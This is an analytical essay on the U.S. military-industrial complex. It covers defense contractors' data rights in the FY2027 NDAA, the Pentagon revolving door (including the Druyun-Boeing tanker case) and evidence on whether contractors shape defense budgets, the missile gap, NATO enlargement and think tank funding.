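*Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Goodlander, 2026) would give the government "government purpose rights" by default. These rights let the government use data and share them with other companies for government work, but not for commercial sales. A contractor that wanted tighter restrictions would have to identify each item, document that it had paid for the development privately, and prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence". If it failed to provide the paperwork, the government would get the rights.

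This would reverse the position of a Pentagon buyer who suspects that taxpayers paid for a design but cannot prove it. But the default covers only data that a contractor delivers, so a buyer who forgets to order the drawings still wouldn't get them. The rule would also apply only to future contracts. For a weapon with a single supplier, those include any new award made after the law takes effect, so the rule could eventually reach the F-35's later support contracts.

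The wording on commercial products also matters, because companies with civilian customers have the most reason to avoid defense contracts. Harrigan said the amendment made exceptions for commercial items, but in the June 3 draft the word "noncommercial" appears only in a clause on incorrect markings, not in the default itself. The Senate committee's version is clearer because its default covers data from contracts for noncommercial products, according to Defense Daily.

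The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, along with a possible limit on contractors' share buybacks. Besides the default on data rights, the bill would let troops repair equipment under urgent conditions, according to the committee's summary. It would also let the military hire other companies for repairs during wartime, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*.

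The full House passed its bill 216–212 on July 22. A week later Robertson (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that the final law would probably include a right to repair. The Senate never passed its bill, because a motion to bring it to the floor failed 50–46. In September POGO expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. The issue was still contentious on October 28, when Jovovic (2026) wrote in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* that lawmakers had to balance the military's need for data against the industry's fear of losing revenue and control.

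The contractors therefore had another chance to remove the provision in private negotiations, as in 2025. But their position was weaker than the year before, when the House bill contained the industry's preferred alternative and negotiators could choose between two rival approaches or discard both. In 2026 both texts contained the same basic rule, that the government gets the rights unless the contractor can justify withholding them.

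## Officials who move between the Pentagon and its contractors

Contractors can reach the Pentagon directly, without going through Congress, because they employ many people who used to work there. Some of their executives also take senior Pentagon posts. Malcolm Moos had been reading about this movement in both directions, known as the revolving door, when he began work on Eisenhower's speech. Critics still cite it more than almost anything else as proof of the military-industrial complex. But officials who join contractors may be selling influence or just looking for work in the one industry that needs their knowledge.

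### How a change of job could bias a decision

Officials who hope to work for a contractor may treat it leniently while still in office, even if nobody has offered them a job. After they leave, they can sell their contacts and their knowledge of what the service plans to buy. They may also have seen competitors' bids.

A different worry about executives who enter government is that they will stay loyal to their former company, out of gratitude or because they expect to return. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) gives several examples. Gerald Cann left General Dynamics for the Navy, where he had to choose among three antisubmarine weapons, one of which he had developed. John Deutch, a former member of Martin Marietta's advisory board, approved the rule that let the Pentagon pay part of the cost of mergers, and later approved Martin Marietta's merger with Lockheed.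 Such loyalty is hard to prove. Deutch's superiors were already encouraging mergers, so he might well have made the same decisions without the connection.

C. Wright Mills was more concerned with shared habits of thought. An officer who joins a bomber manufacturer after thirty years of flying bombers may recommend buying more of them no matter who pays him, so an ethics rule cannot address the problem.

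The benign explanation for these moves is that both the Pentagon and its contractors need rare expertise. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024) present this explanation in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, a study the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) conducted for the Pentagon. The former officials they interviewed described themselves as translators who explain to companies what the military wants and to the military what a product can do. Small firms and newcomers need this help most, and some might never sell to the Pentagon without it. According to the study, the large contractors would do business with the Pentagon either way. The expertise argument is therefore weakest for the large contractors, which attract the most criticism.

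### What the counts show

GAO has produced the best counts, by matching Pentagon personnel records with tax data. It found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior or acquisition officials in 2006, and that seven of the companies employed 65% of them. The contractors had reported only 1,263, according to Government Executive (2008). POGO's *Revolving Door Needs Repair* recounts GAO's estimate that at least 422 of these people could have been working on contracts that their former agency or command was responsible for. At least nine could have been working on contracts they had overseen themselves.

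The next count, in GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), covered officials who left between 2014 and 2019. Fourteen large contractors employed 1,718 of them in 2019, including 315 at Raytheon, 289 at Northrop Grumman and 253 at Lockheed Martin. About 94% were mid-level acquisition officials, such as program managers and contracting officers, and only 75 were generals or admirals. The lower total isn't evidence of a decline, because this report covers far fewer companies than the earlier one.

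About 100,660 senior and acquisition officials left the Pentagon in those six years, and the 14 companies employed 1.7% of them, compared with 2.5% of everyone else who left. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, since GAO's more detailed figures include only officials hired after 2016, but they don't suggest that these contractors especially favored people with power over contracts.

The figures for individual companies are more suggestive. Northrop Grumman, with $4.8 billion in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2019, employed 289 of these officials. McKesson, a distributor of drugs and medical supplies, had $2.7 billion in contracts and employed ten or fewer. This difference would be expected under both the benign and the critical accounts. Weapons makers need more military knowledge than a drug wholesaler, and they have more to gain from a friendly negotiator because their products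 have no market price.

Counts of employees also miss people who work for contractors in other ways. The IDA study found that only about 2% of former senior officials worked for the ten largest contractors and about a quarter for the top hundred. Roughly two-thirds had other employers, including small consulting firms whose clients may well be contractors. Others join venture capital firms that invest in companies seeking government money, a route the researcher Alice Eliet-Doillet has studied. Advocacy groups have to count from public sources, which depend largely on what companies and individuals report about themselves. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* warns that the true number of moves is therefore certainly much higher than it could find.

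No count, however complete, can show whether anyone made a different decision because of a job. That takes either a confession or a comparison.

### The Boeing tanker affair

Darleen Druyun, who was the top career official in Air Force acquisition for nearly a decade, made the confession. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, when airlines were canceling orders, Boeing proposed to lease the Air Force 100 of its 767 airliners, converted into tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight. Druyun led the price negotiations.

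Druyun already owed Boeing a favor for hiring her daughter and future son-in-law at her request in 2000. In September 2002 the daughter told Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, that her mother was about to retire and might be interested in working there. Sears and Druyun discussed a job in October, while she was still handling the tanker deal. She joined Boeing in January 2003 as a deputy manager in its missile defense business.

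The affair came out because the lease was controversial for other reasons. Senator John McCain thought it was a bad deal for taxpayers and obtained thousands of Boeing's internal documents. Boeing then had outside lawyers examine how it had hired Druyun, and they found emails about the October meeting, which Sears had described to colleagues as a "non-meeting". Boeing fired Druyun and Sears in November 2003, and its chief executive resigned a week later.

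Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004 but denied having favored Boeing. After failing a lie detector test, she admitted that she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought right, partly as a "parting gift" to her future employer. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) puts the inflated price at $23.5 billion. She had also given Boeing confidential information about a competitor, and she admitted favoring the company in several earlier deals. She was sentenced to nine months in prison and Sears to four. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle the government's claims over the Druyun case and over its possession of a rival's documents in a rocket competition.

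Congress ended the lease in 2004. The first leased tankers had been due in 2006, but Boeing did not deliver the first KC-46, the 767 tanker that the Air Force eventually bought, until January 2019. Until then, the Air Force kept flying tankers built in the 1950s and 1960s. Druyun caused only part of that delay. Northrop Grumman and its European partner won a new competition in 2008, but GAO upheld Boeing's protest. Boeing won the rerun in 2011 and then had serious engineering problems. The cost of the delay is hard to estimate because the savings from avoiding an overpriced lease offset some of the cost of maintaining old aircraft for longer. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the later contract, which had a largely fixed price.

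The affair proves that a senior official can trade favors for jobs and hide it for years, but we can't tell from one case how common this is. A less contentious contract would not have attracted McCain's attention, so similar deals may have gone unnoticed.

### What investors think an appointment is worth

Comparing many appointments would better show how common favoritism is. Luechinger and Moser (2014), whose working paper supplied the examples of Cann and Deutch, examined how share prices moved when news of an appointment came out. If investors expect a connection to be profitable, the company's shares should rise that day.

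The difficulty is that shares move every day for other reasons. The two economists therefore estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market, and counted only the remainder:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* are estimated from the company's past returns. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. When the market rises 0.5%, the shares are expected to rise 0.6%, so if they rise 1.4%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

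They collected appointments to Pentagon posts that need Senate confirmation, from the first President Bush to President Obama, and left out days when the company involved had other important news. That gave them 85 cases of a company with ties to a new appointee. On the day of the announcement, the companies' shares rose by an average of 0.82% more than expected, or $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. The rise was larger for top posts and for appointments that investors had not fully anticipated. When the economists shifted the dates back by 30 to 150 trading days as a placebo test, the effect disappeared. In another 85 cases, where companies hired former appointees, the companies' shares rose by 0.79%, although this result was statistically weaker.

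The rise for people entering government is the more interesting result. Expertise could explain the rise when a company hires a former official, but a company that loses an executive to the Pentagon loses his expertise, so investors must have expected some other benefit. They may have expected favoritism, or only that the new official would keep believing in the kind of weapon his company made, which is the bias Mills described. The study measures investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

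Other research is mixed. Luechinger and Moser cite a study by Fisman and colleagues, who found that companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney did not gain or lose value on news about his career and health. But Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, argue that announcement-day returns need adjusting for what investors already expected. If investors thought an appointment 75% likely beforehand, the announcement-day return reflects only a quarter of the connection's value, so a rise of 0.8% implies that the connection is worth 3.2%. Using betting odds on cabinet nominees in President Trump's first term and under President Biden, they found large share price gains at connected companies when a nominee's chances jumped. Those cabinets included many posts outside defense.

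### What happens to contracts

Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018, and identified those who had worked for any of 187 federal agencies. They then followed each firm's contracts with a given agency before and after the firm hired someone from that agency. This design takes into account that a firm may have been growing generally, or that an agency may have been buying more from the whole industry.

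A firm that hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years was 74% to 87% more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had left longer ago made no difference. Emery and Faccio conclude that firms mainly want current knowledge and connections, and they found no systematic evidence that firms give jobs in return for favors.

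That conclusion is uncertain because the chance of a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the hire, almost as high as it was afterwards. The firm may have hired the official as a reward for that contract, or it may have won the contract on merit and then needed someone to help carry it out. Emery and Faccio looked for a stronger effect among presidential appointees, who have the most power to grant favors, and did not find one. But Druyun was a career official, so this test would have missed a case like hers.

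Their evidence on what happened after the award is stronger. Firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, which should need less renegotiation, so difficult engineering does not explain it well. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin found a similar pattern of low bids and later increases among firms with political connections. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, estimate the added cost at nearly $30 billion over the whole period, or about $1.6 billion a year across the federal government, which spends hundreds of billions a year on contracts. The study covers only top corporate positions, so the estimate excludes any effect of middle-ranking officials, who made up most of the people GAO counted.

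### The cooling-off rules and their gaps

American law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a contractor, and only occasionally whether they may work for one. The main rules, as GAO describes them, are these:

| Restriction | Who it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pay from a contractor | Officials who held certain roles, or made certain decisions, on its contracts above $10 million | 1 year |
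| Representing it to the government on a contract they worked on substantially | All former federal employees | Life |
| Representing it on a contract that was under their responsibility in their last year | All former federal employees | 2 years |
| Representing it to their former agency on any matter | Generals, admirals and senior civilians | 1 year |
| Lobbying on Pentagon matters | The same group | 1 year, or 2 for those of three-star rank and above |

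The ban on pay has an exception for any division of the company that does not make the same or a similar product. Druyun, who had negotiated over aircraft, went to work on missile defense. The bans on representation allow more, because they apply only to direct contact. An official who administered a contract can leave, join the contractor and advise it on that contract, as long as she does not contact the agency herself or reveal nonpublic information.

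Section 1045 of the NDAA for fiscal 2018, which McCain sponsored, was meant to close this gap for senior officials by also banning behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. But according to Levine and colleagues, the Pentagon interprets the ban as covering such help only when it is for lobbying other agencies. A retired general may therefore coach a company in lobbying the Pentagon, where he has friends, but not in lobbying the Commerce Department about a defense matter.

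Enforcement is weak too. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found large gaps in a system that required many former officials to report their jobs with contractors, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1996. The Pentagon does not have to track where its former officials work, and its inspector general does not count violations. In 2019, ten contractors could identify only 816 of the 1,149 former officials GAO found on their payrolls. GAO knew of only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over a decade. This may be because most people obey the rules or because hardly anyone checks.

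Presidents have added ethics pledges for their own appointees and then made exceptions. William Lynn, a Raytheon executive whom President Obama had chosen as deputy secretary of defense, received a waiver on the day Obama tightened the rules on appointees' dealings with former employers. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's pledge on his first day back in office in January 2025.

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen section 1045. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* reports that the proposal would limit the two-year ban to lobbying the office or service where the person had worked, and would end the ban on behind-the-scenes help. Congress had rejected a similar request in 2020. Groups including Public Citizen and POGO opposed the 2026 proposal in a letter, *Coalition Urges Congress to Reject Pentagon Proposal to Weaken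 Lobbying Laws*.

The Pentagon argued that the present rules may harm recruitment and retention and, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, cited an independent report. The Pentagon's wording matches that of the IDA study, which supports only part of the argument. Levine and colleagues found no measurable effect on how long senior officers and civilians stayed. They had stronger evidence that the rules hurt civilian recruiting, but it came from interviews, many with former officials whom the rules restrict. The study makes a good case that section 1045 is confusing. Repealing the ban on behind-the-scenes lobbying would change less than opponents of repeal fear, because the Pentagon already reads the ban narrowly. Narrowing the two-year ban would matter more, because a retired three-star Air Force general could then lobby the defense secretary's staff immediately.

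Longer bans may only postpone the problem. Japan makes officials wait two years before they can use their connections freely. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) finds that Japanese nonprofits gained almost nothing in contract value from hiring officials straight after retirement, and suggests that officials who can help win contracts wait until the two years are up. In Emery and Faccio's American data, by contrast, former officials brought no extra contracts if they joined a firm more than two years after leaving government. If that also holds for the Pentagon, a two-year ban on contact could remove much of the advantage, but only if it also covered advice.

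### Executives in uniform

All these rules are written for people who leave one side before joining the other. On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, who held the same post at Meta; Kevin Weil, the chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had run research at OpenAI. They kept their civilian jobs and were to advise the Army part-time on adopting new technology.

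The Army set a precedent in the Second World War when it made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to oversee production. But Knudsen had resigned from the company in 1940, whereas the four men of Detachment 201 were advising the Army while working for companies that sold to the Pentagon or might want to.

The case for the arrangement is a clear example of the benign account. It holds that the Army has few people who understand how to build AI systems and cannot match technology salaries, but that an executive who would never give up his job may agree to serve for a few weeks a year. The Army said that the four would not work on projects involving their employers or share information that could profit them. Federal law separately forbids officers to take part in decisions that affect their employer's finances.

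These safeguards address open favoritism, such as helping to award a contract to one's own company, but do much less about access and habits of thought. An adviser can stay out of every decision about Palantir and still learn what the Army is worried about, or persuade it that it needs more software of the kind Palantir sells. He also gets to know the officers who will later do the buying. The lobbying ban would not apply when he left the Reserve, because it starts at the rank of brigadier general, and a cooling-off period does little to restrain someone who stayed on the company's payroll while serving.

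## Whether contractors shape budgets and strategy as well as purchases

An executive who persuades the Army that it needs more software has influenced a purchase, but has not necessarily raised the military budget or changed which wars the Army prepares for. The thesis is notorious mostly for claiming that contractors do these larger things too. Those claims are harder to test, because wars, elections and rival powers also affect budgets and strategy.

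### Three falls and a high floor

American military spending has risen and fallen repeatedly since 1950. The table's shares of gross domestic product (GDP) come from the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024), and its inflation-adjusted figures come from a series posted by Brooklyn College.

| Fiscal year | Point in the cycle | Share of GDP | Billions of 1996 dollars |
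|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Korean War peak | 13.8% | 437 |
| 1965 | Low before Vietnam | 7.1% | 268 |
| 1968 | Vietnam peak | 9.1% | 389 |
| 1977 | Low after Vietnam | 4.8% | 233 |
| 1989 | Late Cold War peak | 5.5% | 376 |
| 1996 | After the Cold War | 3.3% | 266 |

Defense spending fell by about 39% after Korea, 40% after Vietnam and 29% after the Cold War. The Center for American Progress' *A Historical Perspective on Defense Budgets* points out that presidents of both parties made the cuts. Contractors cannot stop the budget from falling, but some fall was bound to follow the fighting however strong the industry was, because wartime budgets pay for fuel, ammunition and extra soldiers. The level at which each fall stopped is more informative about contractors' influence.

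In 1950, just before the Korean War, the United States spent $188 billion on defense in 2017 dollars. Spending at its later low points, $407 billion in 1965 and $372 billion in 1976, was about twice that. The Soviet Union is enough to explain both, but it cannot explain the 1990s, when the United States had no comparable rival and still spent about as much as in 1965.

Sapolsky, Gholz and Kaufman (1999), in *Security Lessons from the Cold War*, partly credit contractors for the earlier floors, writing that their lobbying helped hold together support for weapons purchases after Korea and Vietnam. They also found that private contractors employed 400,000 more defense workers in 1999 than in 1976, in the middle of the Cold War.

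But the post-Cold War budget fell most where contractors had most at stake. Procurement funding fell by 60% between fiscal 1985 and 2000, much faster than the budget as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2001*. If contractors had been able to limit cuts to military spending, they should have protected weapons purchases before soldiers' pay.

The rising cost of each service member explains part of the floor. *How Much Is Too Much*, a chapter from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calculates that total spending per active-duty service member has grown by 2.7% a year above inflation since 1950. At that rate, a budget that stayed level from 1977 to 1998 would have supported a force more than 40% smaller by the end. AEI attributes the growth to pay and benefits, the upkeep of aging weapons, and the price of new ones, and considers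 it largely unavoidable. Upkeep and weapons prices include any overcharging by contractors, so the high floor may partly reflect their influence over prices rather than over the total budget.

Constant dollars are a better measure of military spending here than share of GDP, because a contractor's revenue does not shrink when the rest of the economy grows. AEI notes that spending in constant dollars is near its postwar high. People who doubt the thesis usually cite the share of GDP, which averaged 6.6% from fiscal 1954 to 1990 and 3.2% from 1991 to 2023, but that share falls whenever the economy grows faster than the military budget.

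The spending increase that created the floor also had a cause outside the industry. In April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department proposed a large military buildup to contain the Soviet Union. According to *The US Defense Industrial Base*, a study by the Washington defense think tank CSBA, the increases came about only when North Korea invaded the South that June. Spending then tripled in three years. CSBA concludes that the Cold War and the Korean War made a permanent arms industry "more or less unavoidable" for a country that meant to lead the non-communist world.

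The best early case that contractors shape budgets is the spring of 1948, when aircraft makers were desperate for orders. In *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948* (1993), the historian Frank Kofsky argues that officials exaggerated the danger of war partly to rescue those companies. Defense spending rose by almost half the next year. But communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June, so Congress had reasons to spend more that were unrelated to aircraft makers.

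### The $1.5 trillion request

Spending rose again after 2001, reaching 4.7% of GDP in 2010, then fell to 3.0% by 2023. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. The Department of War's (the administration's name for the Pentagon) *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the department's share at $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in 2026. More than half of the department's share would go to procurement and research.

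Kosiak (2026), in *Trump’s $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Request*, calculates that the $1.5 trillion total would exceed the Cold War peak by about 90% after inflation. Beaver (2026), in the Heritage Foundation paper *President Trump’s Potential $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget*, answers that it would be only about 5% of GDP, less than under President Reagan. Both calculations can be right because the economy has grown so much since the 1980s.

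Parts of the request suggest that the industry can raise the total. Kosiak, a former White House budget official, compares the request with official cost estimates for earlier defense plans, including the last ones from Trump's first term and the Biden administration. Both would have cost less than the country was already spending in 2026. The Pentagon had not used up its previous increase either. A 2025 law gave it and related programs $173 billion on top of the regular budget, but the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Defense Funding Put in Context* found that military spending had since been only about $25 billion higher than in the same period a year earlier.

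The figure seems to have come from the president instead. Trump announced it in a social media post on January 7, 2026, writing that he had settled on it after negotiations with members of Congress and other officials, and that he would have stayed at $1 trillion without the revenue from tariffs. The war with Iran had not yet begun, so the need to replace weapons used in it cannot explain the original figure, though it is now one of the main arguments for the request. Contractors may have lobbied privately for more money, but Trump wanted what he called a "Dream Military" and did not need much persuading.

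The industry's weakness can also serve as an argument for giving it more money. In 1988, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Military-Industrial Complex?* called the complex a myth, on the grounds that American industry could no longer surge production and depended on foreign chips. Those claims may have been true, but a company can have trouble making landing gear on time and still have strong support in Congress. The 2027 request includes over $100 billion to strengthen the industrial base. Even Beaver, who supports a large increase, warns that Congress might spend it on local interests.

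Congress did not simply accept the $1.5 trillion request. The administration wanted to pass $350 billion of it without Democratic votes, but by late October Republicans were divided, and Rainey (2026), in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*, reported that officials were planning for closer to $1.1 trillion. Contractors therefore seemed likely to miss out on a very large sum, even though the president's party controlled both chambers. They would still do well, since the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its own smaller total as the largest annual discretionary sum for defense in American history, adjusted for inflation, though only 3.22% of GDP.

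The White House projected a drop to $1.284 trillion in fiscal 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Unveils $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget. What Comes Next?*. Kosiak doubts this drop will happen, because he thinks administrations do not propose sudden reductions once they have raised spending. Eisenhower and Nixon are counterexamples. The record since 1950 supports a more modest version of his point, that budgets fall from their peaks but have never returned to their 1950 level.

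### What moves the budget

Political scientists have used regressions to separate the causes of these rises and falls. In simplified form, the equation they estimate looks like this:

change in spending = *a* + *b* × threat + *c* × public opinion + *d* × deficit + error

The coefficient *c*, for example, measures how much spending changed when opinion changed and the other factors stayed the same.

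In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, Hartley and Russett (1992) used surveys of Americans' views on military spending and found that American military spending consistently followed changes in opinion. Opinion mattered less than Soviet military spending or the gap between Soviet and American spending, but more than the federal deficit or how hostile Soviet behavior was at the time.

*Representing Defense*, a later study of the United States and four Western European democracies, found that defense budgets also influence public opinion. When spending rises, fewer people want it to rise further, and when it falls, more do. This fits poorly with the idea that contractors manufacture support for arms, since they would presumably want that support to last as spending rises. The pattern was similar in all five countries, although their arms industries differ greatly in size.

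Other studies have looked for domestic motives. Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack found in *The Political Economy of US Military Spending* (1979) that spending tended to grow faster in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. In 1982 the sociologists Larry Griffin, Michael Wallace and Joel Devine came closer to testing the influence of business. They found that between 1949 and 1976 military spending rose when profits fell in industries dominated by a few large firms, or when unemployment rose among union members. Christopher Jencks soon challenged their methods. The profit measure also covered big business in general, most of which, as Lieberson had shown, sold little to the military.

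Most of these equations contain no good measure of contractors' influence, and adding one would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an aircraft company persuades the public that the Soviet Union is ahead, and Congress buys more aircraft in response. If the regression controls for public opinion, the increase will appear as an effect of opinion, and the company's influence will not show up. Controlling for the Soviet threat can hide contractors' influence in the same way, because American analysts had to estimate Soviet military spending. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defense, although the Soviet forces it was counting had not doubled.

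*Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (1980) offers some independent evidence on what moves public opinion, relating its longest swings to military events abroad. For example, the share of Americans who wanted to spend less fell before the United States entered the Second World War and rose after it ended. An invasion can change public opinion without a publicity campaign. But few Americans could judge for themselves how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so people with an interest in the answer had more room to mislead them.

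### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies had to guess how quickly the Soviets could build a force of long-range missiles. In 1958 they thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 in the early 1960s. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was far ahead.

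Some of the error was honest, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles he did not have and the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. But the services' estimates also matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Sapolsky and colleagues describe exaggerating the Soviet threat as a normal part of getting a weapon started, since the services always had more proposals than money.

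Convair, the contractor that built America's first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, also took part in the dispute over Soviet missile numbers. One of its vice presidents, Thomas Lanphier, had worked for Stuart Symington when Symington was secretary of the Air Force. Symington was now a Democratic senator who hoped to become president. Lanphier gave him estimates well above the official ones, and in August 1958 Symington took the dispute to Eisenhower. The next year Symington predicted that the Soviet Union would have 3,000 missiles within three years. John F. Kennedy, who defeated him for the nomination, also campaigned on the missile gap.

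Events would probably have gone much the same way without Lanphier. The official estimates were already alarming, the Air Force had its own reasons to give higher ones, and the Democrats wanted to show that a famous general had neglected the country's defenses. Lanphier's figures made Symington's charges more extreme. Convair gained little from the figures in the end, because the Air Force retired the Atlas in 1965 in favor of Boeing's Minuteman.

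The missile gap probably affected what the government bought more than how much it spent. Defense spending rose from $416 billion in 1960 to $444 billion in 1962, in 2017 dollars, and some of the increase went to conventional forces during the Berlin crisis. By 1965 spending was slightly below its 1960 level. But the Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that the gap did not exist. The Air Force wanted many more. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reports that some White House advisers thought far fewer would do, and that McNamara considered 1,000 about the smallest number he could defend in Congress.

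This is good evidence that pressure from a military service and its allies in Congress enlarged the nuclear arsenal. Contractors were part of that alliance, but the same pressure would have existed if the government had built the missiles in its own factories. The missile gap also shows how a president can lose a public argument when the evidence is secret, a problem that has returned with claims about an AI race with China.

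### NATO enlargement

In the 1990s, when the Pentagon was buying much less, contractors had a clear interest in bringing Eastern European countries into NATO. New members would have to make their forces compatible with NATO's, which could mean replacing Soviet aircraft with American ones. The New York Times described the companies' hopes in *Arms Makers See Bonanza in Selling NATO Expansion* (1997).

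The most visible campaigner for NATO expansion was Bruce Jackson, who directed strategic planning at Lockheed Martin and was president of the U.S. Committee to Expand NATO, founded in 1996. He said he did this work in his own time and that the committee was independent of his employer. Norman Augustine, by then the head of Lockheed Martin, toured several countries that hoped to join. In 1998 The New York Times reported that the six largest contractors had spent $51 million on lobbying in two years, though that sum covered every issue they lobbied on.

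This campaign is unlikely to have caused the policy, because the committee did not yet exist when President Clinton decided to enlarge NATO. The Czech and Polish presidents, Václav Havel and Lech Wałęsa, pressed him for membership in April 1993. In January 1994, Clinton said in Prague that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when. James Goldgeier's *Not Whether But When* (1999) traces the decision mainly to Clinton and a few advisers, especially his national security adviser, Anthony Lake.

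Pentagon leaders were reluctant to enlarge NATO and preferred a looser partnership that would not commit the United States to defend new countries or antagonize Russia. William Perry, who had told contractors at the Last Supper to merge, became secretary of defense in 1994. He wanted to postpone enlargement and later wrote that he had considered resigning over it. So the military and the industry did not act together, contrary to what the thesis would predict. The companies' side prevailed because the White House also supported enlargement.

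Contractors could still have affected the Senate vote in April 1998, which approved the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO by 80 to 19. Approval required two-thirds of those voting, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had switched sides. Contractors' lobbying might conceivably have won that many votes, but the treaty also had the support of the president, most Republican leaders and well-organized Polish-American and other ethnic groups.

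NATO enlargement brought American arms makers less business than expected, at least at first. Poland agreed in 2003 to buy 48 F-16s from Lockheed Martin with an American government loan, but Hungary and the Czech Republic leased Swedish fighters. Enlargement would very probably have gone ahead without the arms makers' support, perhaps a little later or by a narrower vote.

### Contractors' money in think tanks

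Unlike Jackson's committee, which openly campaigned for a policy, think tanks present themselves as independent. They supply most of the outside advice that officials receive, and many take money from contractors. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), a Quincy Institute report by Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, found that the hundred largest defense contractors gave at least $34.7 million to the top 50 American foreign policy think tanks between 2019 and 2023. Northrop Grumman gave the most. The true total is higher, because more than a third of the think tanks did not disclose their donors.

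That is about $7 million a year, a small fraction of what defense companies spend on lobbying. It may buy more attention per dollar, because an analyst from a research institute sounds less self-interested than a lobbyist. In 2023, Freeman examined mentions of think tanks in three leading newspapers' articles about American military involvement in Ukraine. About 85% of the mentions went to institutions that took money from the defense industry.

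This does not show that the money changed anyone's advice. The institutions that contractors fund also tend to be large, with many experts who answer journalists' calls, so newspapers might have quoted them just as often without the money.

Defense contractors can influence policy by funding think tanks even if no analyst changes his mind. Think tanks usually answer the charge that their analysts sell their opinions by saying that donors choose institutions that already agree with them. This is plausible, and the same difficulty arises with campaign contributions to members of Congress from shipyard towns, who may already support shipbuilding. But the funding can still increase the number of experts on one side. Suppose five analysts favor a new bomber and five oppose it, and a manufacturer then pays for five more posts at institutes that favor it. A congressional committee looking for experts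 will now find twice as many supporters as opponents.

There is also some evidence of direct pressure. For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed people who had worked on nuclear weapons policy at leading think tanks. Some said they had avoided certain subjects or softened their conclusions so as not to upset a donor. These interviews can show that self-censorship happens but not how common it is, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. A stronger test would follow the same institute before and after it gained or lost a contractor's money for unrelated reasons. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin used a similar approach to study companies whose political allies suddenly died.

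The Quincy Institute, which published both Kosiak's criticism of the $1.5 trillion request and the counts of contractors' donations, was founded to argue for a more restrained foreign policy. Its donors, too, presumably prefer analysts who agree with them. Quincy publishes its donors' names, so readers can at least take this into account.

### Hartung and Freeman's case

In *The Trillion Dollar War Machine* (2025), William Hartung and Ben Freeman argue that contractors rarely need to win a particular argument about war, because they help decide which arguments officials hear. The companies pay for research and lobbying, hire retired generals and employ voters in many districts. A president who wants to spend more therefore has studies, witnesses and supporters ready, while one who wants to pull troops out of a region has to build his own case against people who have been making theirs for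 years.

Contractors seem to have played a small part in the missile gap and in NATO enlargement, because many others wanted the same thing. Hartung and Freeman would reply that the industry helped create some of that support, an influence that a search for one decisive lobbyist would miss. By 1958, the Air Force had worked alongside aircraft companies for years, and its officers could expect to work for them later.

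Kosiak cites a 2022 study by a Quincy panel, which estimated that a more restrained strategy for countering China, together with changes to other missions, would cost about $150 billion a year less than the budget approved for 2026. AEI argues that the United States has not chosen such a strategy because it has more commitments than any other country and more to lose. Presidents of both parties have taken the same view since 1950. Contractors may have persuaded them, but allied governments also support the commitments, as do many American officials who have never worked for a contractor.

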